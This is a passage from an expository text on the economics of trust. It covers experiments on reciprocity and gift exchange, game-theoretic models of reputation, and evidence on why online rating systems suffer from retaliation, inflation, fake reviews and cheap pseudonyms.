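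| Version | Average sent | Average returned |
|---|---|---|
| Investment game | $5.97 | $4.94 |
| Agent cannot return money | $3.63 | n/a |
| Principal makes no decision | n/a | $2.06 |

By this measure, about 42 per cent of the money that agents returned was not a response to being trusted. The remaining $2.88 is Cox's evidence of reciprocity. This evidence is mixed, because the averages differed significantly but a test comparing the full distributions found no significant difference. Nine of the 26 agents who received money returned none of it, including four whose principals had sent all ten dollars. Cox attributed only a third of the returned money to reciprocity in an earlier run of the design, reported in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (2000).

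Later attempts to find the effect have had mixed success. Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, found reciprocity with Cox's design after accounting for inequality between the partners. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the experiment online with a non-university sample of Americans. Principals again sent less when agents could not return anything, but agents who received their money automatically did not return significantly less than those whose principals chose to send it. *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity* repeated a different kind of experiment, a well-known 2006 study, and found no support for the idea that people who receive help become more helpful in return.

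Much of what looks like repaid trust may therefore be ordinary generosity. The review by Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describes two experiments that support this. In the one by Ashraf and her co-authors, what agents gave away in a separate game, where nobody had done them a favour, explained most of the variance in what they returned. In the other, agents who returned at least a third of the money gave away $1.89 on average in such a game, compared with 83 cents for the others. If generosity is the main cause, a principal gains more by choosing generous agents than by hoping that her trust will make them return more. She should not choose them by how trusting they are, though. When the same people played both roles, those who had sent at least half of their money as principals returned 16 per cent as agents, and the rest returned 18 per cent.

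The money that principals send is just as hard to interpret. Nineteen of Cox's 30 principals sent something even when they could get nothing back. Dunning and colleagues argue that people often trust strangers because they feel they ought to, and because refusing would imply that the stranger is dishonest. They tested this with payoffs half those of the entrusting game. In two studies, 63 and 56 per cent of participants trusted a partner who would respond to their choice, but only 31 and 36 per cent took the same risk when the researchers presented it as a game in which both players chose at once. Participants' expectations about their partner explained only part of the difference.

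Players may also bring in rules that the experimenter does not know about. The anthropologist Lee Cronk ran the game among the Maasai and told half of the pairs that it was an *osotua* game, after a local bond in which people ask for help only out of genuine need. In those pairs, principals sent less and agents returned less. Someone unfamiliar with the custom could easily have mistaken this for distrust.

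### Gift exchange in the laboratory

An employer who pays a fixed wage but cannot check how hard people work is in much the same position as the principal in the investment game. In 1982 the economist George Akerlof described such employment as a partial exchange of gifts, in which the firm pays more than it has to and the worker does more than the firm could enforce.

Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993), in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?*, used a laboratory market to test whether people repay trust when they have nothing to gain. Buyers offered prices, and a seller who accepted one then chose the quality of the good. The buyers stood for employers, the price for the wage and the quality for effort. Buyers offered far more than the market-clearing price, and sellers responded on average with higher quality, as the buyers had expected. Selfish sellers would have delivered the lowest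 quality whatever the price, so buyers would have had no reason to pay more than the minimum.

Paying a generous price earns a buyer more only if the seller raises quality enough in response. In *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets* (1998), by the same economists, a buyer earns (y − p) × q, where y is a fixed value, p is the price and q is the quality. If y is 120 and the lowest possible quality is 0.1, a buyer who pays 30 and gets the lowest quality earns 9. If she pays 60, she earns only 6 at that quality, but 24 if the seller responds with a quality of 0.4. Paying 60 therefore earns her more than 9 if the seller responds with a quality above 0.15.

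The 1998 experiment also showed that the buyers' generosity was largely calculated. When sellers could choose the quality, buyers offered more than twice the lowest price a selfish seller would accept. When the experimenters fixed the quality in advance, the same buyers kept trying to push prices down to that minimum. Even so, many sellers repaid the generous offers with higher quality when they could choose it.

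### Gift exchange at work

A laboratory market lasts a few hours at most, and the participants know that researchers are studying them. Field experimenters have therefore hired people for real jobs without telling them about the research. *Fairness and Effort* points out that one-off jobs let researchers distinguish a response to fair pay from an effort to protect a continuing relationship.

For *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work* (2006), Uri Gneezy and John List hired students to enter a library's books into a computer for six hours at 12 dollars an hour. When they arrived, some learned that they would get 20 dollars instead. In the first ninety minutes, the better-paid students entered about a quarter more books than the others, but the difference then faded. Door-to-door fundraisers who received an unexpected pay rise also collected more money than the others before lunch, but not after.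 The groups were small, but in both jobs Gneezy and List would have got more for their money by paying the ordinary wage.

Stefano DellaVigna, John List, Ulrike Malmendier and Gautam Rao ran three field experiments for *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* (2022), varying workers' pay, the value of the work to the employer and whether workers received an unexpected gift. People worked even when they earned nothing extra for it, but they did not work harder when their effort was worth more to the employer. This suggests that they took satisfaction in doing their part and cared less about how much the employer gained. Gifts did not raise productivity, but they did make workers more willing to do extra work. The researchers think this is partly because extra work responds much more strongly to incentives than productivity does.

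### What makes people repay

Theories of reciprocity usually assume that people respond to intentions, so a worker who gets a high wage through a clerical error would owe the employer no thanks. Cox's comparison, described above, gave mixed evidence for this when the act was kind, but intentions may matter more when it is unkind. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People regularly refuse low offers, but Sally Blount found that they did so less often when a random device made the offer. Gary Charness, whose study Cox also summarises, found that workers in a gift-exchange experiment gave somewhat more when chance or an outsider had set their wage than when the employer had. This may be because workers resent a stingy employer more than they appreciate a generous one.

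According to Matthew Rabin's influential 1993 theory, an act is kind only if the giver gives something up. Collins's *The Paradox of Trust* describes a puzzle that follows from this, which it takes from the economist Robert Sugden. Suppose the principal in the entrusting game is certain that the agent will honour her trust. She then expects trusting him to raise her payoff from 10 to 20, so she gives nothing up and, by Rabin's measure, has not been kind. The agent therefore has no kindness to repay, and her certainty was misplaced. Guilt would have the opposite effect, since an agent who hates to disappoint people should be more reliable when the principal expects more. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2018) tested whether reciprocity drives some people and guilt drives others, so that the two effects cancel out on average, but found little evidence for this.

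Unfair treatment can hurt a principal at least as much as generosity helps her. *The Behavioral Economics of the Labor Market* explains that people judge pay against what they think they are entitled to, and that losses affect them more than gains. This may be why the effect of a rise wears off. On the first morning, 20 dollars an hour is more than the worker expected, but by the afternoon he may see it as his normal wage, and losing it would feel like a loss.

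Some agents repay nothing, however kindly the principal treats them. *Reciprocity Effects in the Trust Game* classes 26 per cent of its 192 participants as free riders. If everyone else honoured trust, a principal in the entrusting game would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing her trust honoured, above the 50 per cent she needs. But if she lost more than about 18 through betrayal, on top of the 10 she gave up by trusting, a 74 per cent chance would no longer be enough.

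### Large stakes

Few experimenters can afford to test whether people still repay trust when they could gain a lot of money by not doing so. Fehr, Fischbacher and Tougareva (2002) came closest in *Do High Stakes and Competition Undermine Fairness?*, by running the gift-exchange market in Moscow, where participants in the high-stakes version earned two to three times their monthly income. Wages were typically three times the competitive level, the same as when the stakes were a tenth as large, and workers still repaid high wages with enough effort to make them profitable for employers. Other researchers have raised the stakes in the ultimatum game with similar results. When Lisa Cameron let people bargain over as much as three months' income, proposers offered the same share as at lower stakes and responders rejected offers only a little less often.

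These results make it hard to argue that people stop reciprocating once real money is involved. But the Moscow participants earned their money over ten rounds, so each round was worth roughly a week's income, and a worker could save only part of that by shirking. The researchers also raised wages and the temptation to shirk together, so they did not test what happens when the temptation grows and employers' generosity stays the same. At the highest wages, workers put in slightly less effort in the high-stakes version than in the ordinary one.

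The risk of relying on gratitude depends on how many people are trusted as well as how much is at stake. An employer with a hundred workers can pay generously and absorb the losses from the quarter or so who give nothing back. Someone who hands her life savings to one adviser cannot spread the risk this way, and no experiment has shown that gratitude would stop an adviser from keeping the money if he could.

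## How does the wish for a good name restrain an agent?

An adviser who feels no gratitude towards a client may still refrain from stealing her savings if his other clients would hear about it. He has a reputation to protect, which is what other people believe about him based on his past conduct. Clients who leave after hearing of a theft may be protecting themselves, given what they have learned about him, rather than punishing him.

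Economists usually model this restraint by assuming two types of agent: steadfast agents, who always honour trust, even against their own interests, and self-interested agents, who honour it only when they benefit. An agent knows its own type, but principals know only how common each type is and what the agent has done so far. The agent's reputation is the probability principals assign to its being steadfast.

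### Two rounds of the entrusting game

Suppose that 30 per cent of agents are steadfast and, for now, that there is no discounting. An agent plays the entrusting game twice, with a different principal each time, and the second principal knows how the agent treated the first. If the game were played only once, the principal would not trust the agent, because she needs 50 per cent of agents to be steadfast.

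A self-interested agent will betray in round two. If it also betrays in round one, it takes 30 but reveals that it is self-interested. The second principal then keeps what she has, so the agent gets 10 in round two and 40 in total. If it honours trust in round one, it gets 20 and can take 30 in round two if the second principal trusts it, for a total of 50.

Self-interested agents can't all honour trust in round one, though. If they did, good conduct would tell the second principal nothing. She would still put the chance of a steadfast agent at 30 per cent and refuse to trust, so honour would bring only 20 + 10 and betrayal would pay better. They can't all betray either. Good conduct would then prove that an agent was steadfast, the second principal would trust it, and a self-interested agent would gain by honouring. In equilibrium, they honour with a probability h that leaves the second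 principal exactly undecided:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7h) = 1/2, so h = 3/7.

The first principal therefore expects honour with a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 60 per cent, so she trusts the agent. If the agent honours her trust, the second principal trusts it half the time. Honouring trust in round one thus earns the agent 20 immediately and an average of 20 later, the same total of 40 that it would get from betrayal.

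By the same calculation, the chance that the agent honours trust in round one is twice the share of steadfast agents, as long as that share is below one half. A share of 1/4 is therefore enough for trust when two rounds remain. The share needed falls to 1/8 with three rounds and halves again with each added round. With ten rounds, the first principal will trust if she thinks one agent in a thousand is steadfast.

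The following table shows a longer game in which 10 per cent of agents are steadfast. The reputation shown is for an agent that has honoured trust in every round so far.

| Rounds left, including this one | Steadfast share needed for trust | Agent's reputation | Chance that a self-interested agent honours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/32 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 10% | 78% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 12.5% | 43% |
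| 2 | 1/4 | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 0% |

When five or more rounds remain, self-interested agents behave exactly like steadfast ones, so good conduct does not improve anyone's reputation. An agent could honour trust fifty times in a long game and still have the 10 per cent reputation it started with. But an impatient agent, with a discount factor below 1/2, would betray the first principal who trusted it, because the extra 20 it could take in the next round would be worth less to it than 10 today.

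Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, applied this reasoning to a reputation for toughness. A chain store faces a possible rival in each of several towns, one after another. Fighting a rival costs the store more than giving way, so it has no reason to fight in the last town, and backward reasoning implies that it will not fight in any. But if rivals see even a small chance that the store enjoys fighting, a store that doesn't enjoy it will still be ready to fight in all but the last few towns, and most rivals will stay away. Concern for reputation can therefore support bullying as well as honesty. A companion paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, explored the same idea in richer settings.

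Milgrom also noticed that the doubt can be very slight. Even if every rival knows that the store dislikes fighting, the store may still fight, provided the rivals aren't sure that the others know it too.

### Does anyone behave like this?

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with a lending game. In each of eight rounds, a lender decided whether to lend, and if they did, the borrower either repaid or kept the money. The experimenters set a small probability that the borrower's payoffs would make repayment the better choice. According to the theory, even borrowers who gained by keeping the money should repay in the early rounds and default more and more often towards the end.

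Play roughly followed this pattern. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the deviations by assuming that people came to the laboratory already believing that about 17 per cent of borrowers would repay even when it was against their interest. This belief is reasonable, since many people return money in one-off trust games. In the entrusting game, 17 per cent would be enough to support trust until three rounds from the end.

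Ochs and Neral ran a second test in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building* (1992). With the same payoffs as Camerer and Weigelt, they got much the same results. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. The kind of beliefs Camerer and Weigelt had proposed could not explain this.

The theory predicts that a stronger temptation to betray goes with more trust, and it would be surprising if real lenders reasoned this way. Suppose the payoff from betrayal in the two-round example rises from 30 to 35. Self-interested agents still honour trust in round one with a probability of 3/7, because that figure depends only on the principal's payoffs and the share of steadfast agents. But the second principal now has to trust an agent with a clean record 60 per cent of the time, instead of 50, to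 keep self-interested agents indifferent between honouring and betraying trust in round one. The experiments support the broad pattern of good conduct early and betrayal late better than they support the exact probabilities.

### What a patient agent can count on

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied the reputation of a long-lived agent that meets a new principal in every round, with no known last round. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson 2013) explains their result. Suppose principals can observe the agent's past conduct and think there is some chance, however small, that it is the kind of agent that always acts in a certain way. If the agent is patient enough, it then earns almost as much in every equilibrium as it would if it could publicly bind itself to act that way. This rules out the outcomes that are bad for the agent, which are among the many that the folk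 theorem allows in an endless game.

The proof works by counting how often high effort can surprise customers. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, a firm chooses between high and low effort, and each customer orders either a customised product or a standard one. Customers order the customised product only if they think high effort is more likely than not. A firm that works hard earns 2 from a customised order and nothing from a standard one. Suppose the firm's reputation, meaning the probability customers assign to its always working hard, starts at one in a thousand. Each time customers see high effort after thinking it no more likely than low effort, that reputation at least doubles. After nine such surprises it is above one half, and from then on every customer orders the customised product. A firm that always works hard therefore loses at most nine rounds of earnings. With a discount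 factor of 0.99, it averages at least 1.83 a round out of a possible 2.

The argument fails for the entrusting game because a principal who withholds trust sees nothing of the agent's conduct, whereas customers in the example see how hard the firm works even when they order the standard product. Mailath and Samuelson call this case the purchase game, which has the same payoffs as the entrusting game in different units. Even if customers think the firm may be steadfast, the game has an equilibrium in which the firm gains nothing from trade, however patient it is. This problem doesn't arise if there is a known last round and enough agents are steadfast, because backward reasoning then settles how the agent would respond to trust. Otherwise, an honest newcomer may need to show its conduct to people who don't yet rely on it, perhaps by giving away samples.

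### Paying more than cost

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in 1981, and Carl Shapiro in 1983, explained how a good name can restrain sellers even if none of them is honest by nature. Customers pay more than the product costs to make, so a seller who loses its good name also loses that profit.

Suppose a jar of pure honey costs 10 to produce and a jar diluted with syrup costs 6. Customers can't tell the difference until they have eaten it, and they never return to a seller who has cheated them. Diluting the honey gains the seller 4 a jar, once. Selling pure honey at a price p earns p − 10 in every period. At an interest rate r, those future earnings are worth (p − 10)/r today, so honesty pays if

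p ≥ 10 + 4r.

At 5 per cent a period, the price has to be at least 10.20. If customers took ten periods to notice the syrup, the price would have to be about 12.50. When detection is slow, honest buyers have to pay a larger premium to keep the seller honest.

A rival could offer honey at 10, but at a price so close to cost, it would have nothing to lose by diluting the honey. Customers who understood this would take the low price as a warning and would not believe that the honey was pure.

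Klein and Leffler argued that the profit doesn't attract more and more sellers because sellers compete by spending on things that become worthless if their customers leave, such as an expensive sign or an advertising campaign. Shapiro argued that a newcomer has to begin by selling pure honey at the price of diluted honey, because nobody believes its claims yet. It loses 4 on the first jar and then earns 0.20 a period, a return of exactly 5 per cent. The premium only repays what the seller spent on building its name.

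Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* uses data on recalls and share-price reactions to them to estimate how much a firm's good name is worth. In his model, a recall signals low effort and lowers both the firm's price and its value, which then climb steadily until the next defect. He estimates that reputation accounts for 8.3 per cent of firm value, and that welfare reaches only 26 per cent of the best possible level. These figures depend on the model, but they suggest that firms are still often careless even though they want a good name. He proposes a tax on recalls combined with a steady subsidy, which would bring back control by penalising recalls.

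### Why good names wear away

Customers often see only how a job turned out, and even a careful roofer's roof can leak. Suppose careful work turns out well two times in three and careless work one time in three. If customers think a roofer is 50 per cent likely to be careful, one bad result lowers their estimate to 33 per cent. If they are 99 per cent sure he is careful, the same result lowers it only to 98 per cent.

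A single lapse barely damages an excellent reputation, so an agent that has one can be careless now and then. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that this eventually destroys the reputation of a self-interested agent. The lapses add up in the record, and customers almost surely learn that the agent is self-interested. Such an agent cannot permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium in a single round. If customers observe its conduct perfectly, the reputation can last, because a single lapse would expose the agent at once.

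This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's. Theirs concerns what a patient agent can expect, at the outset, to earn, and the agent may lose its reputation too late to affect that figure much. The loss matters much more to customers who arrive late, so, as Cripps and colleagues point out, customers may clearly prefer one place in the queue to another.

Something similar happens in a career. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes Bengt Holmström's model of a worker whose ability nobody knows, including the worker. Employers pay what they expect her to produce, so she works hard because good results make her look able. Employers allow for this effort when they judge her ability, but she can't relax, since poor results would make her look less able than she is. If the employers' initial estimate counts for as much as one year's results, her first year has a weight of 1/2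 in their next estimate, while her tenth has a weight of only 1/11. Her effort therefore falls over her career.

A firm can benefit when its customers constantly fear that it has gone bad, because the fear gives it a lasting reason to protect its reputation. In another model by Mailath and Samuelson, an inept owner may take over a firm at any time without customers noticing. Customers never become certain about the firm, so every result continues to affect their opinion of it, and a competent owner may always work hard if the cost is low enough.

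A firm's incentive to invest in quality also depends on the kind of news that reaches customers. Wolitzky describes a model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm's quality depends on its past investment. If customers learn from breakthroughs, such as a drug's occasional dramatic effects, a firm invests while its reputation is low and stops once it is high. If they learn from breakdowns, a firm with a good name invests to protect it, and a firm with a bad name may stop investing.

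### When looking good means acting badly

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a market in which an expert's wish to look good destroys all the gains from trade. A car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. Later customers see which repair he made but not whether it was the right one. A good mechanic wants to make the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine.

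Suppose the right repair is worth 10 to the customer and to a good mechanic, the wrong one is worth −20 to each, and 1 per cent of mechanics are bad and replace every engine. A good mechanic who is honest replaces half of all engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that a mechanic is bad. Customers who expect good mechanics to be honest would still hire him after seven replacements in a row, when the probability that he is bad is 56 per cent, but not after eight, when it is 72 per cent.

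A good mechanic who has honestly replaced seven engines may find that the next car needs a new engine too. If he replaces the engine, he gains 10 but loses his business. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 20 but proves that he isn't the bad kind, and he can then expect 10 from every later customer. He prefers the tune-up if his discount factor is above 0.75. Customers can work this out, so nobody hires a mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row. A mechanic who has replaced six then faces the same choice, because a seventh replacement would end his business, so nobody hires him either. The same reasoning applies after five replacements, after four, and so on back to the first customer, who doesn't hire him.

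Patience usually supports honesty, but here it makes the good mechanic less honest. The calculation assumes that customers always hire a mechanic once they know he is good. Without that assumption, customers may hire him occasionally, but his average payoff still falls towards zero as he becomes more patient.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (2008), by Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, identifies two conditions behind this result. Customers can refuse to deal with the expert, and any conduct that would make them want to deal with him can be mistaken for a sign that he is bad. The paper suggests that doctors and stockbrokers might face the same problem. Letting customers learn whether the repair worked doesn't solve it unless the information is perfectly accurate. Steadfast mechanics help only if they are common enough, and when both steadfast and bad mechanics are rare, the steadfast ones have to far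 outnumber the bad ones.

Limiting how much customers remember doesn't help much either. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, found that if customers see only a limited number of recent periods, the market still fails when that number is large, and when it is small, customers learn too little to affect their decisions. Ely and Välimäki found that the problem can be avoided when customers also have long-run objectives.

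Whether the market collapses completely depends on the details of the model, but the temptation is more general. Wolitzky gives the example of a financial adviser who wants to seem clever. If everyone expects one asset to do better than a second, recommending the second makes her look less clever, so she may keep quiet about evidence in its favour.

Customers may also reward the wrong behaviour. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, studied vehicle emission inspections in California. Drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, and demand also responded to a garage's failure rate across all its customers. A garage could therefore attract drivers by being lenient, which would harm everyone who breathes the exhaust.

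### Names for sale

A self-interested agent has no reason to protect its name in its last round, unless it can sell the name. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) models a market where clients know a firm's name and record but can't see when its owner changes. In the model, an owner about to retire gets a better price for a name with a clean record, so he has as strong a reason to perform well as a young owner does.

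Suppose that in the entrusting game, a clean name secures one round of trust for its buyer. If it sells for over 10 more than a tarnished one, a retiring agent does better not to betray trust in its last round. An honest buyer would pay up to 10 for the name, because trust raises its payoff from 10 to 20, while a buyer who plans to betray would pay up to 20. The chance to sell the name gives the retiring agent a reason to behave well, but the name may go to a buyer who will betray trust.

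Tadelis similarly found that able agents cannot outbid less able ones for good names, so a good name does not reliably identify an able owner. In the related model by Mailath and Samuelson that Wolitzky summarises, competent newcomers buy middling names and build them up. Inept ones buy either poor names or excellent ones, which they then run down. (An agent that can simply drop a bad name and take a new one, as many online sellers can, poses a different problem.)

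Tadelis found that telling clients when a name changes hands can make society worse off. If clients stop relying on a name once its owner has sold it, buyers will pay less for it, and a retiring owner has less reason to keep its record clean.

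## Why do rating systems fail, and what repairs them?

In the models of reputation, each new principal knows how the agent treated earlier ones. Strangers lack that knowledge, so online marketplaces supply it through rating systems. A rating system has to record how the agent behaved, tie the record to an identity the agent can't easily abandon, and show the record to the next principal before she decides.

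Researchers have studied eBay's rating system more than any other. In its early form, buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale and add a one-line comment. A trader's score was the number of people who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones. Buyers usually paid before the seller shipped the goods, so the buyer was the principal and the seller had more opportunity to cheat.

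### What is a good record worth?

Sellers with good ratings tend to get higher prices, but they may also write better listings and answer questions faster, so a simple comparison can exaggerate what the ratings are worth. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by running an experiment with one of the researchers, a postcard dealer whose account had a score above 2,000 and just one negative rating. He put together 200 matched pairs of lots and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his own account and the other to one of seven new accounts that he also ran. He gave buyers the same service under every name.

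The established account sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new accounts sold 56 per cent. Allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established account 8.1 per cent more, or a little over a dollar on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise. It was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but its 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero. Some of the premium may also have come from old customers who remembered the dealer. Before the experiment, 17 per cent of the people who bid on the established account's lots had rated him, compared with 11 per cent of those who bid on the new accounts' lots.

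Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that weekly sales went from growing by 5 per cent to shrinking by 8 per cent after a seller's first negative rating. Further negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster and did much less damage. Perhaps sellers took less care once they had no spotless record to protect, though a first complaint may also be an early sign that a business is in trouble for other reasons. Sellers also received more negative ratings than usual just before they left eBay, as one would expect if they no longer needed a good reputation.

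Buyers can only respond to a record they look at. In a second experiment, Resnick's team gave some of the dealer's new accounts one or two negative ratings, then offered another 35 matched pairs of lots. The accounts with negative ratings sold 14 lots and the clean ones sold 16, with no significant difference in price. The sample was small, but buyers had good reason to care about the ratings. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no blemish had a problem in 0.7 per cent of sales, against 2.5 per cent for similar sellers with one blemish. The researchers suspected that most buyers saw only the overall score and never clicked through to the details. Resnick and colleagues point out that Cabral and Hortacsu's earlier results support this, because the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it next to the score in 2003.

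### Retaliation and silence

Buyers on eBay gave sellers negative ratings in only about 1 per cent of sales. Some unhappy buyers were probably afraid to complain, because eBay used to publish each rating as soon as it came in, and a seller who got a bad one could give the buyer a bad one in return.

In *Engineering Trust* (2012), Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels looked for signs of this in 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. About 70 per cent of buyers and sellers left ratings. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49 per cent of sales, but both did in 64 per cent. Their ratings also matched much more closely when the seller rated second, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.35 when the buyer rated second.

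The timing of ratings also suggests that sellers retaliated. Where both sides left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating, the seller had gone second more than 85 per cent of the time. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day, whereas those who gave a negative rating after receiving a positive one took about three days. Retaliation could also benefit sellers, because eBay let the two parties cancel their ratings by mutual agreement, and a buyer who had just received a negative rating had a reason to agree.

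A complaint mostly helps later buyers, so even a small risk of retaliation may keep a buyer quiet. Her silence leaves the agent as well off as if she had never noticed the problem.

Bolton and colleagues compared two repairs. In a blind system, neither side sees the other's rating before leaving its own. In a one-sided system, buyers can leave an extra rating that sellers cannot answer. Both carry a risk, because people also report good sales in the hope of a favour in return. If a marketplace removed every chance to reciprocate, satisfied customers might stop leaving ratings, and complaints would be over-represented. In the version of the study published in 2013, laboratory tests suggested that redesigned feedback could produce more accurate ratings, more trust and more efficient trade. eBay had already added one-sided ratings in spring 2007, while keeping the old mutual ratings.

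### Rating inflation

Blind ratings can still become less informative over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market that hid each side's rating until both had rated or the rating period had ended. Employers' average rating of workers rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with a perfect five stars rose from 33 to 85 per cent.

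Scores might have risen because workers got better, so the researchers looked for other signs of what employers thought. For a time, the marketplace also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. Private ratings fell over this period while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28 per cent gave at least four stars in public. Work that employers called "terrible" in written comments received an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The researchers estimated that lower standards accounted for more than half of the rise in scores over six years.

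Employers may have been kinder in public because they feared retaliation, but they also seem to have been reluctant to harm a worker's prospects, even anonymously. After ten months, the marketplace began to publish averages of the private ratings in batches, so that workers generally couldn't tell who had given which rating. If employers had only feared retaliation, this change should have made no difference. Instead, the private ratings began to rise immediately, while employers' written feedback changed little.

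This reluctance can reinforce itself. When most workers have five stars, a worker with four can lose a job, so a considerate employer who would once have given four now gives five. Four stars then become rarer and more damaging. Ratings deter bad conduct because they can do harm, so people who don't want to do harm will inflate them. Filippas and colleagues found rising ratings in all five marketplaces they examined, and left open whether anyone can design a system that resists the trend.

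Inflated ratings can still be useful if good and bad agents receive different ones. Suppose that good sellers get a complaint in one sale out of a hundred and bad sellers in one out of ten. Both get mostly good ratings, but a good seller has a 78 per cent chance of making 25 sales without a complaint, and a bad seller only 7 per cent. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) fitted a more detailed model to eBay data and estimated that after 25 transactions, buyers could classify a seller correctly with a likelihood above 95 per cent, despite biased ratings. A busy seller soon reaches 25 transactions, but the first few customers have little record to judge by.

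### Bought reviews and false accounts

A rating may also come from someone who was never a real customer. When eBay introduced ratings in 1996, any member could rate any other. By 2000 it accepted ratings only from the two parties to a sale, so anyone who wanted a fake rating had to stage a sale first. Resnick's team still easily planted the negative ratings for their second experiment by setting up fictitious buyers, buying a few lots from their own accounts and complaining about the goods.

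Sellers could also earn a misleadingly good score from honest ratings. eBay added together the ratings that people received as buyers and as sellers, although buyers have little chance to cheat. Cabral and Hortacsu (2004), in an earlier version of their paper, described how sellers could in effect buy a reputation by making purchases and collecting praise for them. Scoring the two roles separately would prevent this.

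In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio tracked Amazon products whose sellers recruited people through private Facebook groups to write fake reviews. Buying reviews raised a product's average rating only briefly. After sellers stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that sellers mostly used fake reviews to promote poor products, and that genuine customers corrected the ratings only after the products had disappointed them.

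Somebody who controls many accounts can use them to praise one another instead of recruiting reviewers. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, warn that this becomes easier when the traders are computer programs, because software can also create and coordinate the accounts. Checking ratings one at a time is a weak defence. A marketplace would do better to make it hard to create many identities, which would also help against cheats who return under new names.

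### Starting again under a new name

Suppose an agent in the entrusting game can betray a principal, drop its name and return in the next round as a newcomer. If principals trust newcomers at once, the agent can take 30 in every round without being punished. Principals can't tell a returning cheat from an honest beginner, so they can prevent this only by treating all newcomers worse than agents with a clean record.

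The simplest way to deter cheats who return as newcomers is to withhold trust from all newcomers for a few rounds. A returning cheat then gets 10 per round instead of 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses 9 in present value from one round of distrust, which is less than the 10 it gains by cheating, so it still comes out ahead. With two rounds, it loses 9 + 8.1, or 17.1, and cheating leaves it worse off. An honest newcomer loses even more, because its period of distrust starts immediately rather than a round later.

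| Rounds of distrust | Cost to a returning cheat | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 17.1 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 27.1 |

Principals lose as well, since they would have earned 20 by trusting an honest newcomer and get 10 by refusing. If one agent in ten leaves after each round and a new one takes its place, 19 per cent of agents are in their first two rounds at any time. The community therefore loses 19 per cent of everything that trust could have added. It can reduce this loss by distrusting newcomers in their second round only about one time in eight, which is just enough to make cheating unprofitable. An honest newcomer then loses about 11 instead of 19. (Waiting also isn't much of a deterrent if a cheat can register several names in advance and let them all age together. Newcomers have to give something up under each name.)

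*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proved that a loss of this kind is unavoidable when names are free. In its model, members of a large population meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone can look up the full history of any name, some players leave each round, and people occasionally make mistakes. Newcomers have to cooperate with established players, who sometimes take advantage of them. If a share α of players leaves each round, the average payoff falls short of full cooperation by a fraction α/(2 − α), or about 5 per cent when turnover is 10 per cent. The loss is smaller than in the entrusting game, partly because established players gain some of what newcomers give up, whereas a principal who refuses to trust gains nothing by refusing.

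No other arrangement does noticeably better. Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers, on average, or some of them would cheat and start again. Transferring something from newcomers to established players creates this gap with the least waste. Friedman and Resnick also considered distrusting newcomers only if someone had misbehaved in the previous round. This works if nobody ever makes a mistake, but in a large population somebody does in almost every round, so newcomers are distrusted nearly all the time. A threat that everyone will stop cooperating for good after a single betrayal is even more fragile, because one malicious player could end cooperation for the whole community.

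Real communities impose dues on newcomers in various ways. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the one without an established reputation had to send his cards first. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to a known buyer immediately. Buyers paid the postcard dealer's new accounts less, which could be another example, although Resnick's team couldn't tell whether the discount was the right size to deter cheating.

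Suspicion can do more harm where people come for support. Friedman and Resnick describe an online group for parents of premature babies that discovered an impostor. Many parents stopped posting, and the group began checking that members really had premature babies. The atmosphere put off some newcomers, who presumably needed the group as much as anyone.

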